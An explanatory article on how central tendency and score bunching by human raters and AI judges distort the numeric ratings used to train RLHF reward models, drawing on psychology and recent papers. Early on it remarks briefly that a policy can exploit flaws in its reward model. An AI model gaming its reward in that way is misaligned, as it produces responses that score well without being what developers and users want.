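# Central tendency in numeric ratings used to train reward models

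## What is a reward model, and where do its ratings come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models build one when they can't check responses with a program, as they can by running tests on code. For example, no formula can determine whether a eulogy is moving or an explanation is clear. Developers instead collect judgments of sample responses from people or other AI systems and train a network to predict them. Some of these judges rate responses on a short numeric scale, such as 1 to 5, and their ratings tend to cluster, often in the middle. Psychologists use the term central tendency for a rater's habit of giving scores closer to the middle of the scale than the responses deserve. Whether this habit harms a reward model, and the AI system that learns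 from it, depends a good deal on how developers use the ratings.

Reward models are part of a wider method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they sample responses, have people or an AI judge assess them, and fit a reward model to the assessments. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This loop can run for thousands of batches without a human rater, so any error in the reward model affects the policy repeatedly. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward is only a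 proxy for what they want and a policy can exploit its flaws.

### One pair of responses, four ways to judge it

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. Response A explains that starch recrystallises quickly at temperatures just above freezing, and advises freezing the loaf. Response B says the cause is the dry air in the refrigerator, and advises wrapping the loaf tightly. A rater finds A better, though B reads well and its advice is harmless. A response's latent quality is how good this rater considers it to be. Nobody observes latent quality directly, and how much information about it the data contain depends on the form the rater fills in.

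| Format | Question to the rater | What the rater enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | How good is this response? (asked for each) | A: 4, B: 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which response is better? | A |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much? | A is slightly better |
| Continuous scale, 0 to 100 | Where on this line does the response belong? (asked for each) | A: 78, B: 64 |

The rating and the slider record how good each response is. If both responses were poor, the rater could enter 2 and 1, but either kind of comparison would look the same as it does in the table. Comparisons, however, do not depend on what a "4" means to a particular person, so a stricter rater who enters 3 and 2 still picks A. A rater with only five scores to choose from may also give both responses a 4 and still prefer A. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives this possibility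 as a reason not to derive comparisons from ratings.

Work on reward models uses "Likert scale" for almost any short ordered scale, although Rensis Likert, the social psychologist it is named after, meant the combined score over a whole set of statements that people agree or disagree with. Wang and colleagues use "Likert-5" for the rating of a single response. Lambert uses "Likert" for a five-point comparison of two responses, where 1 means that A is much better, 5 that B is much better, and 3 that they tie. A reader who sees "most annotators chose 3 on a Likert scale" therefore needs to know which kind of scale it was, because a 3 means a middling response on a rating form but a tie on a comparison form, where both responses may be excellent. Some comparison forms have no midpoint. Anthropic's early RLHF work used eight grades of preference, so annotators could not choose a tie.

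### From judgments to a training loss

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its network to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the judgments. Most reward models use one of two losses.

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself. If *s* is the rating and *r* the model's output, the loss for one response is the squared error:

loss = (*r* − *s*)²

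A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons. It rests on an old statistical model of contests, in which the chance that one response wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response the rater chose:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Halfway through training in the bread example, the network returns 3.4 for A and 3.2 for B. Against the ratings of 4 and 3, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.20 on average. For the comparison, the difference in reward is 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance of winning and a loss of 0.60. A network that gave each response an even chance would have a loss of 0.69. The network is therefore fairly close as measured by squared error, but its comparison loss is only a little better than chance because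 the two rewards barely differ.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 0.60. The same change raises the average squared error to nearly 10,000. A regression reward model therefore learns the raters' scale as well as their opinions, including any compression of ratings towards the middle, while a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from which response won.

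The second formula can handle graded comparisons with a small change. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards, so that a clear win required a larger difference. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", so the bread pair would count once and a pair graded "much better" would count three times.

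### Who collects numbers, and who collects comparisons

Most human data for RLHF consists of comparisons, and much of the detail in them never reaches the reward model. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure in well-known projects from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Annotators see two responses and grade the difference between them. Developers then discard the grade, so "much better" and "slightly better" both count as a win. They either drop neutral answers or count them as half a vote for each response. When several annotators judge the same pair, the loss effectively averages their votes. If two out of three prefer A, training moves A's predicted chance of winning towards two thirds. Lambert calls reducing the grades to binary labels the most common practice. The Llama team dropped the margin term, which used the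 grades, in Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

Human ratings of single responses are rarer. The main public source is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series of datasets. For HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same annotators then made graded comparisons of the two responses to each prompt. NVIDIA later published these comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare the two kinds of judgment on the same responses. The comparison form had no "equally good" option because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior".

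The HelpSteer datasets have since moved further towards comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. So even data without ratings can contain averaged numbers. As of 2026, Lambert counts the two HelpSteer preference datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models.

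Human judgments are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and notes that many new teams use no human data. Numeric ratings return with AI judges, which can score as many responses as a developer can pay to process. Much of this work follows *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 63,967 prompts, had four language models answer each one, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score the resulting 255,864 responses. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given written descriptions of what each score meant, and it scored all four responses to a prompt together, which Cui and colleagues hoped would keep its standard steady. They then averaged the four scores for each response to get a single reward score.

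Developers often convert ratings of this kind into comparisons. They take the highest-scoring response to a prompt, pair it with a lower-scoring one, and train on the pair as though someone had compared the two directly. A distortion in the ratings can then affect a Bradley-Terry reward model without being noticed. If the judge gave both responses a 4, the ratings alone don't show which should be preferred.

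The recipe was still in use in 2025, though no longer everywhere. The open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 relied on UltraFeedback-style pipelines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on OLMo 2's successor, describes a different method for the model's reasoning version. The preferred response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, and neither is scored. The non-reasoning version's training data still included some AI-judged pairs.

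### When the judge's score is the reward

Developers can also skip the dataset and the separate reward model, and have an AI judge score the policy's responses during training. *Olmo 3* uses a program to check answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, but uses an AI judge for general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts in the reasoning model's reinforcement learning. The judge, a language model called Qwen3 32B, gives each response a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. It sometimes has a reference answer to compare against. The algorithm subtracts from each score the average for all responses to the same prompt, and discards any prompt whose responses all scored the same, since these provide no training signal.

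A middle course is the generative reward model, a language model trained to write a critique before giving a score. In May 2025 Wang and colleagues found theirs more accurate than their Bradley-Terry reward models, and more accurate still when they averaged 32 scores. They also thought the approach much less practical for RLHF, because one judgment required over a hundred times as much computation. Still, NVIDIA used a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that December, and the recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows it. There the judge reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. It repeats this for every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would require 28 judgments.

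Papers from 2026 do not agree on whether the judge should produce a number. *CE-RM* (2026) presents a small generative reward model that scores responses one at a time, and reports better results than much larger judges that compare pairs. *CE-RM* still suggests adding a few reliable human scores as anchors. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a judge that gives a whole number from 1 to 10. If the software fails three times to find a number in the judge's output, it enters a 5, so some scores near the middle of the scale may not come from the judge.

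Other designs avoid the overall score. With a rubric, the judge answers true or false to one criterion at a time. In the scheme *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, each criterion marked true earns its weight, and the rest earn nothing. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings and compares them with a method that uses the probability a judge gives to its preferred answer.

All of this comes from published recipes, mostly for open models. The largest commercial developers do not publish how they divide their data between people and AI judges, or what share of it consists of ratings.

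Three things can distort a rater's opinion before it reaches training as a number. Raters may bunch their scores because of caution, doubt or the wording of the scale, so that responses worth a 5 and a 3 get a 4 and a 3. The scale also has a limited number of steps, so it can't record differences smaller than one step or quality beyond either end. Developers may then average scores across annotators, aspects or repeated ratings from one judge, which makes a unanimous 3 indistinguishable from an even mix of 1s and 5s. Moving every score towards the middle is harmless if the order stays the same, because the same response is still rated highest. The damage is harder to undo when two responses of unequal quality get the same score, or when averaging puts the worse one ahead.

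## Why do human raters keep to the middle of a scale?

Suppose that the written descriptions for a five-point scale, correctly applied, would give a response the score *d*. A rater with central tendency gives it a score closer to 3. In its simplest form the habit is

score = 3 + *c* × (*d* − 3), with *c* between 0 and 1

When *c* is 1 the rater is accurate, and when *c* is 0 every response gets a 3. At 0.5, a response that deserves a 5 gets a 4, and one that deserves a 1 gets a 2. Real raters have to round to whole numbers and are rarely this regular. Central tendency is a relation between the scores a rater gives and the scores the responses deserve, but a dataset of ratings contains only the scores given.

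### What a pile of 3s can mean

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) lists the errors that examiners make when they mark essays and speaking tests. One is restriction of range, in which a rater's scores cluster around any point on the scale. Central tendency is the special case in which they cluster near the middle. Leniency is a separate error, in which the rater's scores are all too high. The table shows how a rater with each habit might score five responses, next to the scores of an accurate rater who happened to receive a mediocre batch.

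| Rater | Scores the responses deserve | Scores the rater gives |
|---|---|---|
| Central tendency | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Restriction of range, around 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
| Leniency | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| Accurate, with a mediocre batch | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |

The rater with central tendency and the accurate rater with the mediocre batch give the same five scores. A histogram shows only the scores, so we can't use it to distinguish the two raters, however many ratings it includes. Mediocre batches are plausible in reward modelling because all the responses to a prompt may come from one model and share its strengths and mistakes.

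In the much-cited *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition With a Many-Faceted Rasch Model*, Engelhard (1994) analysed 264 compositions from a state writing test in Georgia, which 15 raters had marked. About 80% of the ratings fell in the two middle categories of the scale. Engelhard took this as a sign of central tendency, which may be right, but perfectly accurate raters would also put 80% of the essays in the middle if writing ability follows a bell curve and the outer categories begin about 1.3 standard deviations from the average. The figure is better evidence that scores can bunch in the middle even when a scale has no single midpoint for a cautious rater to choose.

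To tell whether middling scores come from a rater's bias or from mediocre responses, researchers need a second source of information about the same responses. Eckes describes comparing the rater with other raters or with benchmark scores that a group of experts has agreed on. Other raters are easier to find, but comparing against them reveals only a rater who is more cautious than the rest. If everyone in the pool avoids 1s and 5s, each rater looks normal. Statistical indices of rater centrality have the same weakness when they are calculated from the pool's own scores.

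### The pull of the usual level

Some of the oldest evidence for a pull towards the middle comes from judgments of physical size, where the right answer can be measured. Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913) reprints an experiment from 1910 in which ten students looked at a square of grey card for five seconds, waited another five, and then picked the matching size from 30 squares on a wall. Each series used five sizes. From one series to the next, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added a larger one, so that the same square could start as the largest of its group and end as the smallest. On average, the students judged a 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest of the five, and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. They also overestimated squares in general, but with a few exceptions their judgments still shifted towards the middle of the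 group.

In earlier work on arm movements, Hollingworth had found hardly any such error when people judged a distance on its own. So the pull comes from the other items in the series, and it is towards the middle of those items, which need not be the middle of the scale. A rater whose batch consists mostly of 4s should drift towards 4. This mechanism therefore draws ratings to the middle of the scale only when the usual response belongs near the middle.

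Why would anyone judge in this way? The leading explanation is that it makes sense when one is unsure. Crawford (2019), in *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination*, sets out the best-known version, the category adjustment model, in which a judgment is a weighted average of a noisy memory and prior knowledge of the category. Applied to ratings, it becomes

report = *w* × impression + (1 − *w*) × usual level

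The impression is what the rater makes of this particular response, and it contains some random error. The usual level is the average quality of responses of this kind. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If the quality of responses varies around the usual level with variance *V*, and the random error in the rater's impressions has variance *N*, the average squared error of the reports is

*w*²*N* + (1 − *w*)²*V*

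The first term is the noise that the rater passes on. The second is the bias that comes from dragging unusual responses towards the average. A larger *w* increases the noise and a smaller one increases the bias, and their sum is smallest when

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

The best *w* therefore falls as the impression gets noisier. Suppose the usual level is 3 and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the best report for a rater whose impression of a response is 5.

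| Standard deviation of the error in impressions | Best *w* | Report after an impression of 5 | Average squared error if the rater reports raw impressions | Average squared error at the best *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The middle row shows the reason most clearly. A response that seems like a 5 to the rater could be worth a 5, or it could be a 4 that the rater overestimated. If quality follows a bell curve, responses worth a 4 are about four and a half times as common as responses worth a 5. Even allowing for how unlikely the overestimate is, the response is about 2.7 times as likely to be worth a 4 as a 5. Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, derives a similar trade-off for judgments of time intervals, where the best strength of the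 pull toward the middle also depends on how noisy the measurement is and how widely the intervals vary.

If *w* were the same for every response, the pull toward the middle would not change their order. But *w* is lower for responses that are harder to judge. Suppose a plain answer is worth a 4 and the rater can assess it well (*w* = 0.8), while a technical proof is worth a 5 but the rater can barely follow it (*w* = 0.2). On average, the plain answer gets 3.8 and the proof 3.4. Each rating is a reasonable guess given what the rater knows, yet the worse response gets the higher rating. Adding similar raters would not help, because they would all make the same adjustment. A reward model trained on such ratings would tend to undervalue good responses that are hard to check and overvalue bad ones that are hard to check.

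### Is the pull really towards the average?

Not everyone accepts the Bayesian account. Duffy, Huttenlocher and Crawford (2006) tested it in children in *Children use categories to maximize accuracy in estimation*, but Duffy later turned against it. The rival explanation is that people's judgments drift towards whatever they have just seen. The line before a very long one is usually shorter, and the line before a very short one is usually longer, so this drift would also make judgments bunch in the middle, even if people hadn't learned the average.

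Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated one of the experiments behind the Bayesian account. Forty-one people each saw 192 lines and reproduced the length of each from memory. The original researchers had averaged their data before analysing it, but Duffy and Smith analysed 7,751 judgments individually. They estimated that each extra pixel in the average length of all earlier lines added 0.087 pixels to a person's answer. When they also accounted for the length of the preceding line, that estimate fell to 0.038 and was no longer statistically significant, while the preceding line had a small but clear effect. They also found little sign that people learned the range of lengths as the experiment went on, which a Bayesian judge should do.

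Crawford, replying to a similar reanalysis of another dataset, objected that the average of everything seen so far barely changes late in an experiment, so a regression of this kind can easily miss its influence. Crawford's own analysis found both pulls, and the pull towards the long-run average was larger. Duffy and Smith (2019), in *Omitted-variable bias and other matters*, replied that this analysis left out the length of the line, and that the effect of the long-run average was no longer significant once they included it.

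The two explanations are hard to separate because an item well above the average is usually also above the item before it. Saarela, Niemi and Olkkonen (2023), in *Independent short- and long-term dependencies in perception*, designed their experiments to separate them. Twelve people compared colours and another twelve compared lengths, in 19,200 trials for each task. The experiments showed a pull towards the long-run average and a pull towards recent items, and each remained after controlling for the other. People with noisier perception also showed more bias, as the formula predicts. This is probably the best evidence so far, and it suggests that both explanations are partly right. The mechanism is still disputed, though. *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory* describes a simulated brain circuit in which memories that shift towards recent items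 produce the long-run pull by themselves.

A pull towards recent items is the more troublesome of the two for ratings, because a response's score then depends on when the rater saw it. If the previous response counts for a tenth of the judgment, a response worth a 4 gets 3.7 after a 1 and 4.1 after a 5. Both round to 4 on a five-point scale, so the order of presentation would change the rating only when a response falls near the boundary between two points.

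The evidence so far concerns lines, colours and squares. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) notes that most work on how people summarise groups of objects has used simple stimuli, and that much less is known about how people evaluate complex ones. An experiment closer to a rating task gives some reason for caution about the Bayesian account. In *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, Alexi, Cleary and colleagues (2018) asked 103 young women to judge pictures of bodies by placing a marker on a line running from an extremely thin body to an extremely large one. For every step up in body size, the marker moved only 0.68 of a step. The Bayesian account predicts about 0.98, because the women's judgments were so consistent. It also predicts a stronger pull towards the middle among less precise judges, which the experiment did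 not find. The 0.68 is approximate because Alexi and colleagues did not know the true weights of the bodies, but earlier researchers who did know them had found 0.72. Alexi and colleagues suggest that the women may simply have been reluctant to use the whole line.

### Some people avoid the ends of any scale

Some people systematically prefer certain answer categories whatever the question, which psychologists call a response style. *Validity of Three IRT Models* names a midpoint style and an extreme style among the four main ones, and describes past research that treats response styles as similar to personality traits, stable over time and consistent across questionnaires. One way to measure a style is to ask people about unrelated things. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* did this with 16 statements, such as "I am a homebody", and counted how often each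 person chose either end point. We wouldn't expect anyone to feel strongly about all 16, so a person who keeps choosing the end points probably has a habit of doing so.

Populations also differ. Chen and colleagues (1995) found that Chinese and Japanese students chose midpoints more than North American students did, and extremes less. But when people describe themselves, moderate answers may come from moderate people, the same problem as with the mediocre batch. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* avoided this by having 22 samples of people rate the same 30 imaginary characters from written descriptions. The samples still differed clearly in their use of extreme and neutral answers, even though they were rating the same characters. Correcting for these differences changed how the samples ranked on conscientiousness. Rating a character from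 a written description is also much closer to an annotator's job than filling in a personality test.

A fixed correction for each nationality would be a mistake, however. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with the format of the questions. Knowledge of the topic seems to matter too. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, reports that people who had learned more about a topic gave more extreme answers to some, but not all, of the questions about it, probably because they were more confident. A rater's apparently cautious temperament may therefore partly be a lack of expertise, and the same person could keep to the middle of the scale when rating answers about tax law but not when rating answers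 about cookery.

*Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that a midpoint style is a particular concern when the true score is far from the middle, which for a reward model means the best and worst responses. If one person scores both responses to a prompt, the style mostly narrows the gap between them, sometimes to a tie. If different people score them, the order can reverse, because a rater who avoids the ends of the scale may give an excellent response a 4 while another rater gives a good response a 5.

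### When a 3 does not mean "average"

Raters also choose the midpoint for reasons that have little to do with how good they think a response is. A rater who has never heard of starch recrystallising can't tell which explanation of why bread goes stale is right. If the form has no "can't tell" option, giving each a 3 is the least committal choice. Another rater may give a 3 to a response that explains a medical condition superbly but gets a dose wrong, because the strengths and the error seem to balance. A dull but harmless response gets a 3 as well. A reward model trained by regression on these ratings would learn to predict a 3 for all of these responses.

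Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, put a follow-up question to survey respondents who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree". Most had no opinion and had picked the midpoint to avoid admitting it. This may well be less common among annotators, who can reread the text they are rating, though paid annotators have their own reasons not to admit that a task is too hard for them.

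Under the Bayesian formula, if a rater learns nothing from reading the response, *w* is 0 and the best report is the usual level, which may well be a 3. But the dataset does not record that this 3 was a guess, so it counts as much in training as a 3 from someone who checked every claim.

Some raters could form an opinion but don't make the effort. Krosnick (1991), in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, calls this satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Answering properly means understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and fitting it to the options. People who satisfice do some of these steps carelessly or skip them. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard and when the respondent has less ability or motivation. An annotator reading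 a long answer outside their own field, late in a shift, could meet all three conditions.

Satisficing can restrict the range of ratings around a value other than the midpoint, as when a hurried rater gives everything a 4 or repeats the previous score. The midpoint is attractive mainly because it is easy to defend, since a single 3 is unlikely to seem absurd to anyone.

One remedy is to remove the midpoint. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* points out that a scale with an even number of points doesn't have one. NVIDIA similarly left "equally good" off a comparison form. This works if the annotator has a view but is reluctant to give it. An annotator who can't tell has to guess, and the data then contain a random preference instead of a tie. People can also still cluster around the centre when there is no midpoint, as Engelhard's essay raters did.

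### Do agreement checks make raters hedge?

Companies that pay for annotation often check whether annotators agree with one another, which in principle gives raters another reason to avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves a 5 out of 5, but expects 20% of colleagues to give it a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5. A 5 would differ from a colleague's rating by 0.9 points on average, and a 4 by 0.5. A 4 is also more likely to match a colleague's rating exactly. The same reasoning moves a 1 up to a 2, because colleagues who disagree with a rating at either end of the scale must have chosen one further in.

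If checking agreement between raters pushes them toward the middle of the scale, the check might not reveal it. Eckes warns that raters can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate, and annotators who gave every response a 3 would agree perfectly.

However, there is little direct evidence that annotators behave like this. Eckes's warning is about what agreement can prove, and does not cover whether checking for agreement changes anyone's scores. HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed most, but this rule would encourage hedging only if the annotators knew about it and thought their pay or future work depended on it. A fair test would give the same responses to two groups of annotators and pay one group for matching their colleagues and the other for matching expert scores that cover the whole scale.

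## Do AI judges bunch their scores too?

AI judges also bunch their scores, even though they have no colleagues to match and no pay to lose. Some give the end scores too rarely, as people with central tendency do. Others give the same score most of the time, often one near the top of the scale. The best evidence that judges avoid the ends comes from a medical test. Scores often bunch near the top when judges rate chatbot answers, the task that matters most for reward models.

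### Clock drawings

In the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate depiction). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans. The sample had 100 drawings for each score except 0, which had 97, so a large number of 1s and 4s from the judges would not simply reflect a lack of very bad or very good drawings. The judges read a short description of each score but at first saw no examples. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary vision models on tens of thousands of drawings that people had already scored.

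OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate of the AI judges. It came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best vision model's 91%. But its average error was larger (0.67 points, compared with 0.52) because it was more often wrong by exactly one point. Many of these one-point errors were at the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100.

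Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first showed GPT-5 thirty example drawings, five for each score, and its average error fell to 0.56. The share of drawings deserving a 5 that received one rose from 22% to 52%, but at the bottom of the scale the share scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. They also removed the medical language from the instructions, in case it was making the scoring cautious. This made the results worse, and GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 5% of the drawings that deserved one. A second set of 386 drawings, from Thailand, showed the same errors toward the middle of the scale.

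### An error at the end of a scale can only go inward

Purely random mistakes could also turn 5s into 4s and 0s into 1s. Scores can't go above 5 or below 0, so any mistake about a drawing that deserves either score moves it toward the middle.

The vision model is a useful comparison because it scored the same drawings on the same scale, so its errors at the ends also had to go inward. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 made an inward error on 34.0% of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6%. But GPT-5 also made more errors overall. The published averages imply that it misjudged about 57% of the drawings and the vision model about 42%, so roughly six in ten errors went inward for both. Zhang and colleagues also compared how steeply each model's average score rose with the human score. GPT-5's slope was lower by 0.049, which makes its gap between the worst and best drawings about a quarter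 of a point smaller than the vision model's. The confidence interval for the difference in slopes ran from 0.002 to 0.096, so the difference might be close to zero.

The vision model does show that the drawings contain enough information for more accurate scoring, so GPT-5's errors can't all come from unclear drawings or erratic clinicians. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the vision model had thousands of examples showing where clinicians put the line between a 4 and a 5, while GPT-5 had only the phrases "reasonably accurate" and "accurate depiction".

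A better test counts the errors in both directions between neighbouring scores. With about 100 drawings at each score, random mistakes should raise about as many drawings from 4 to 5 as they lower from 5 to 4. GPT-5 raised 26 drawings from 4 to 5 and lowered 60 from 5 to 4. At the other end, it raised 57 from 0 to 1 and lowered only two from 1 to 0. Random mistakes don't explain these imbalances well, so GPT-5 seems to avoid the end scores, especially 0.

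GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can give 5s but withholds them. It could equally mean that GPT-5 can't distinguish the two groups. If it were only compressing its scores, the better drawings would still get a 5 more often. Here a 5 is almost no evidence of which drawing is better, and rescaling the scores afterwards would not recover the difference.

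Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned people's tendency to avoid extreme ratings through RLHF. Central tendency would then pass from annotators to AI judges, and on to models trained on their ratings, but the experiments did not test this.

### A favoured score near the top

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied a task much closer to reward modelling. They took 5,000 prompts from the preference data for Tülu 3, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judge models scored each response individually, ten times each. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8, and the preferred responses averaged only slightly higher.

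Some of this bunching may be deserved, because current models seldom write terrible answers. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Either way, many responses tie. The table shows how often two of the judges agreed with GPT-4.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
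| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the five-point scale, Llama agrees with GPT-4 on 92.6% of pairs and InternLM on 85.9%, counting ties as agreement. These figures drop to a half and a sixth when ties don't count as agreement. The longer scale broke many of the ties, but only Llama gained much from it. Llama's correct decisions rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4. For InternLM, both rose by about 18 points, as we would expect if ties were broken at random.

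Where scores bunch depends on the judge as well as the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), AI judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale for the same solutions, so the quality of the solutions can't explain the bunching.

An AI judge's scores can also bunch around two values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. In one comparison with other graders, all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. It gave hardly any scores in the middle of the scale, but its average over a larger set of 150 scores was 5.03, so anyone who checked only the average would think its scores stayed near the middle.

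Bunched scores distort results most when they lie next to a cut-off. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored 2,100 responses for alignment. It used only ten values, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of its scores were either 20 or 30. The cut-off for calling a response misaligned was 30, so the measured rate of misalignment depended mostly on whether the judge gave a 20 or a 30. The researchers relied on a continuous measure for their main results.

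### Judges that agree on order but not on level

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared AI judges with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale, where a 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge set-ups from six model families on 4,501 of these ratings.

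| Judge | Average score, compared with workers | Share of responses scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.23 lower | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.12 higher | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 higher | 97.9% |

Most of the set-ups were harsher than the workers, with 29 giving lower scores on average. Harshness alone does little damage to a reward model. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered pairs of responses about as well as a fine-tuned judge whose average score was 4.4 points higher. Llama had a more serious problem, because its scores barely varied. It gave different scores to the two responses in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had distinguished. In a scheme like *Olmo 3*'s, which discards prompts whose responses all score the same, such a judge would leave very little to train on.

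GPT-OSS's average score almost matched the workers', but its scores varied less and many clustered around 7. Checking only the average would miss this difference, and a developer who kept every response scored 7 or higher would keep far too many.

Every judge set-up ordered pairs of responses better than chance, but the best one agreed with workers on only 65.8% of pairs, with ties counting as half. A simple statistical model trained on other workers' ratings, using only the words in each response, reached 64.3%. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement is probably due to the workers' own inconsistency. Lyu and Thompson removed almost all of the judges' average bias by recalibrating their scores against workers' ratings, but the scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings.

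The judges ordered responses better when they saw some examples and scored all the responses to a task together. But this change also made one fine-tuned judge's scores a worse measure of which tasks the AI handled well. Their correlation with workers' average ratings of each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096, because the scores had become close to a ranking of the responses within each task. The change would therefore make the judge worse for measuring how well AI does a job, but better for reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score for each prompt, since only differences within a prompt then count.

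### Round numbers and longer scales

A longer scale often doesn't stop a judge from bunching its scores, because the judge may go on using a few numbers it favours. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to score the same responses on many ranges, some deliberately odd. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, 7.0 becomes 80, so a response could lose 20 points merely because the top of the range wasn't a round number.

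A preference for round numbers can't fully explain the bunching, since the most common score on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 was 4.6. GPT-5-mini was also judging its own responses, many of which answered mathematics problems and may have deserved full marks. But the responses were the same for every range, so the changes in scoring must come from the scale.

Kim and colleagues remedied the problem for some tasks by telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended prompts it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because "excellent" is harder to define than "correct".

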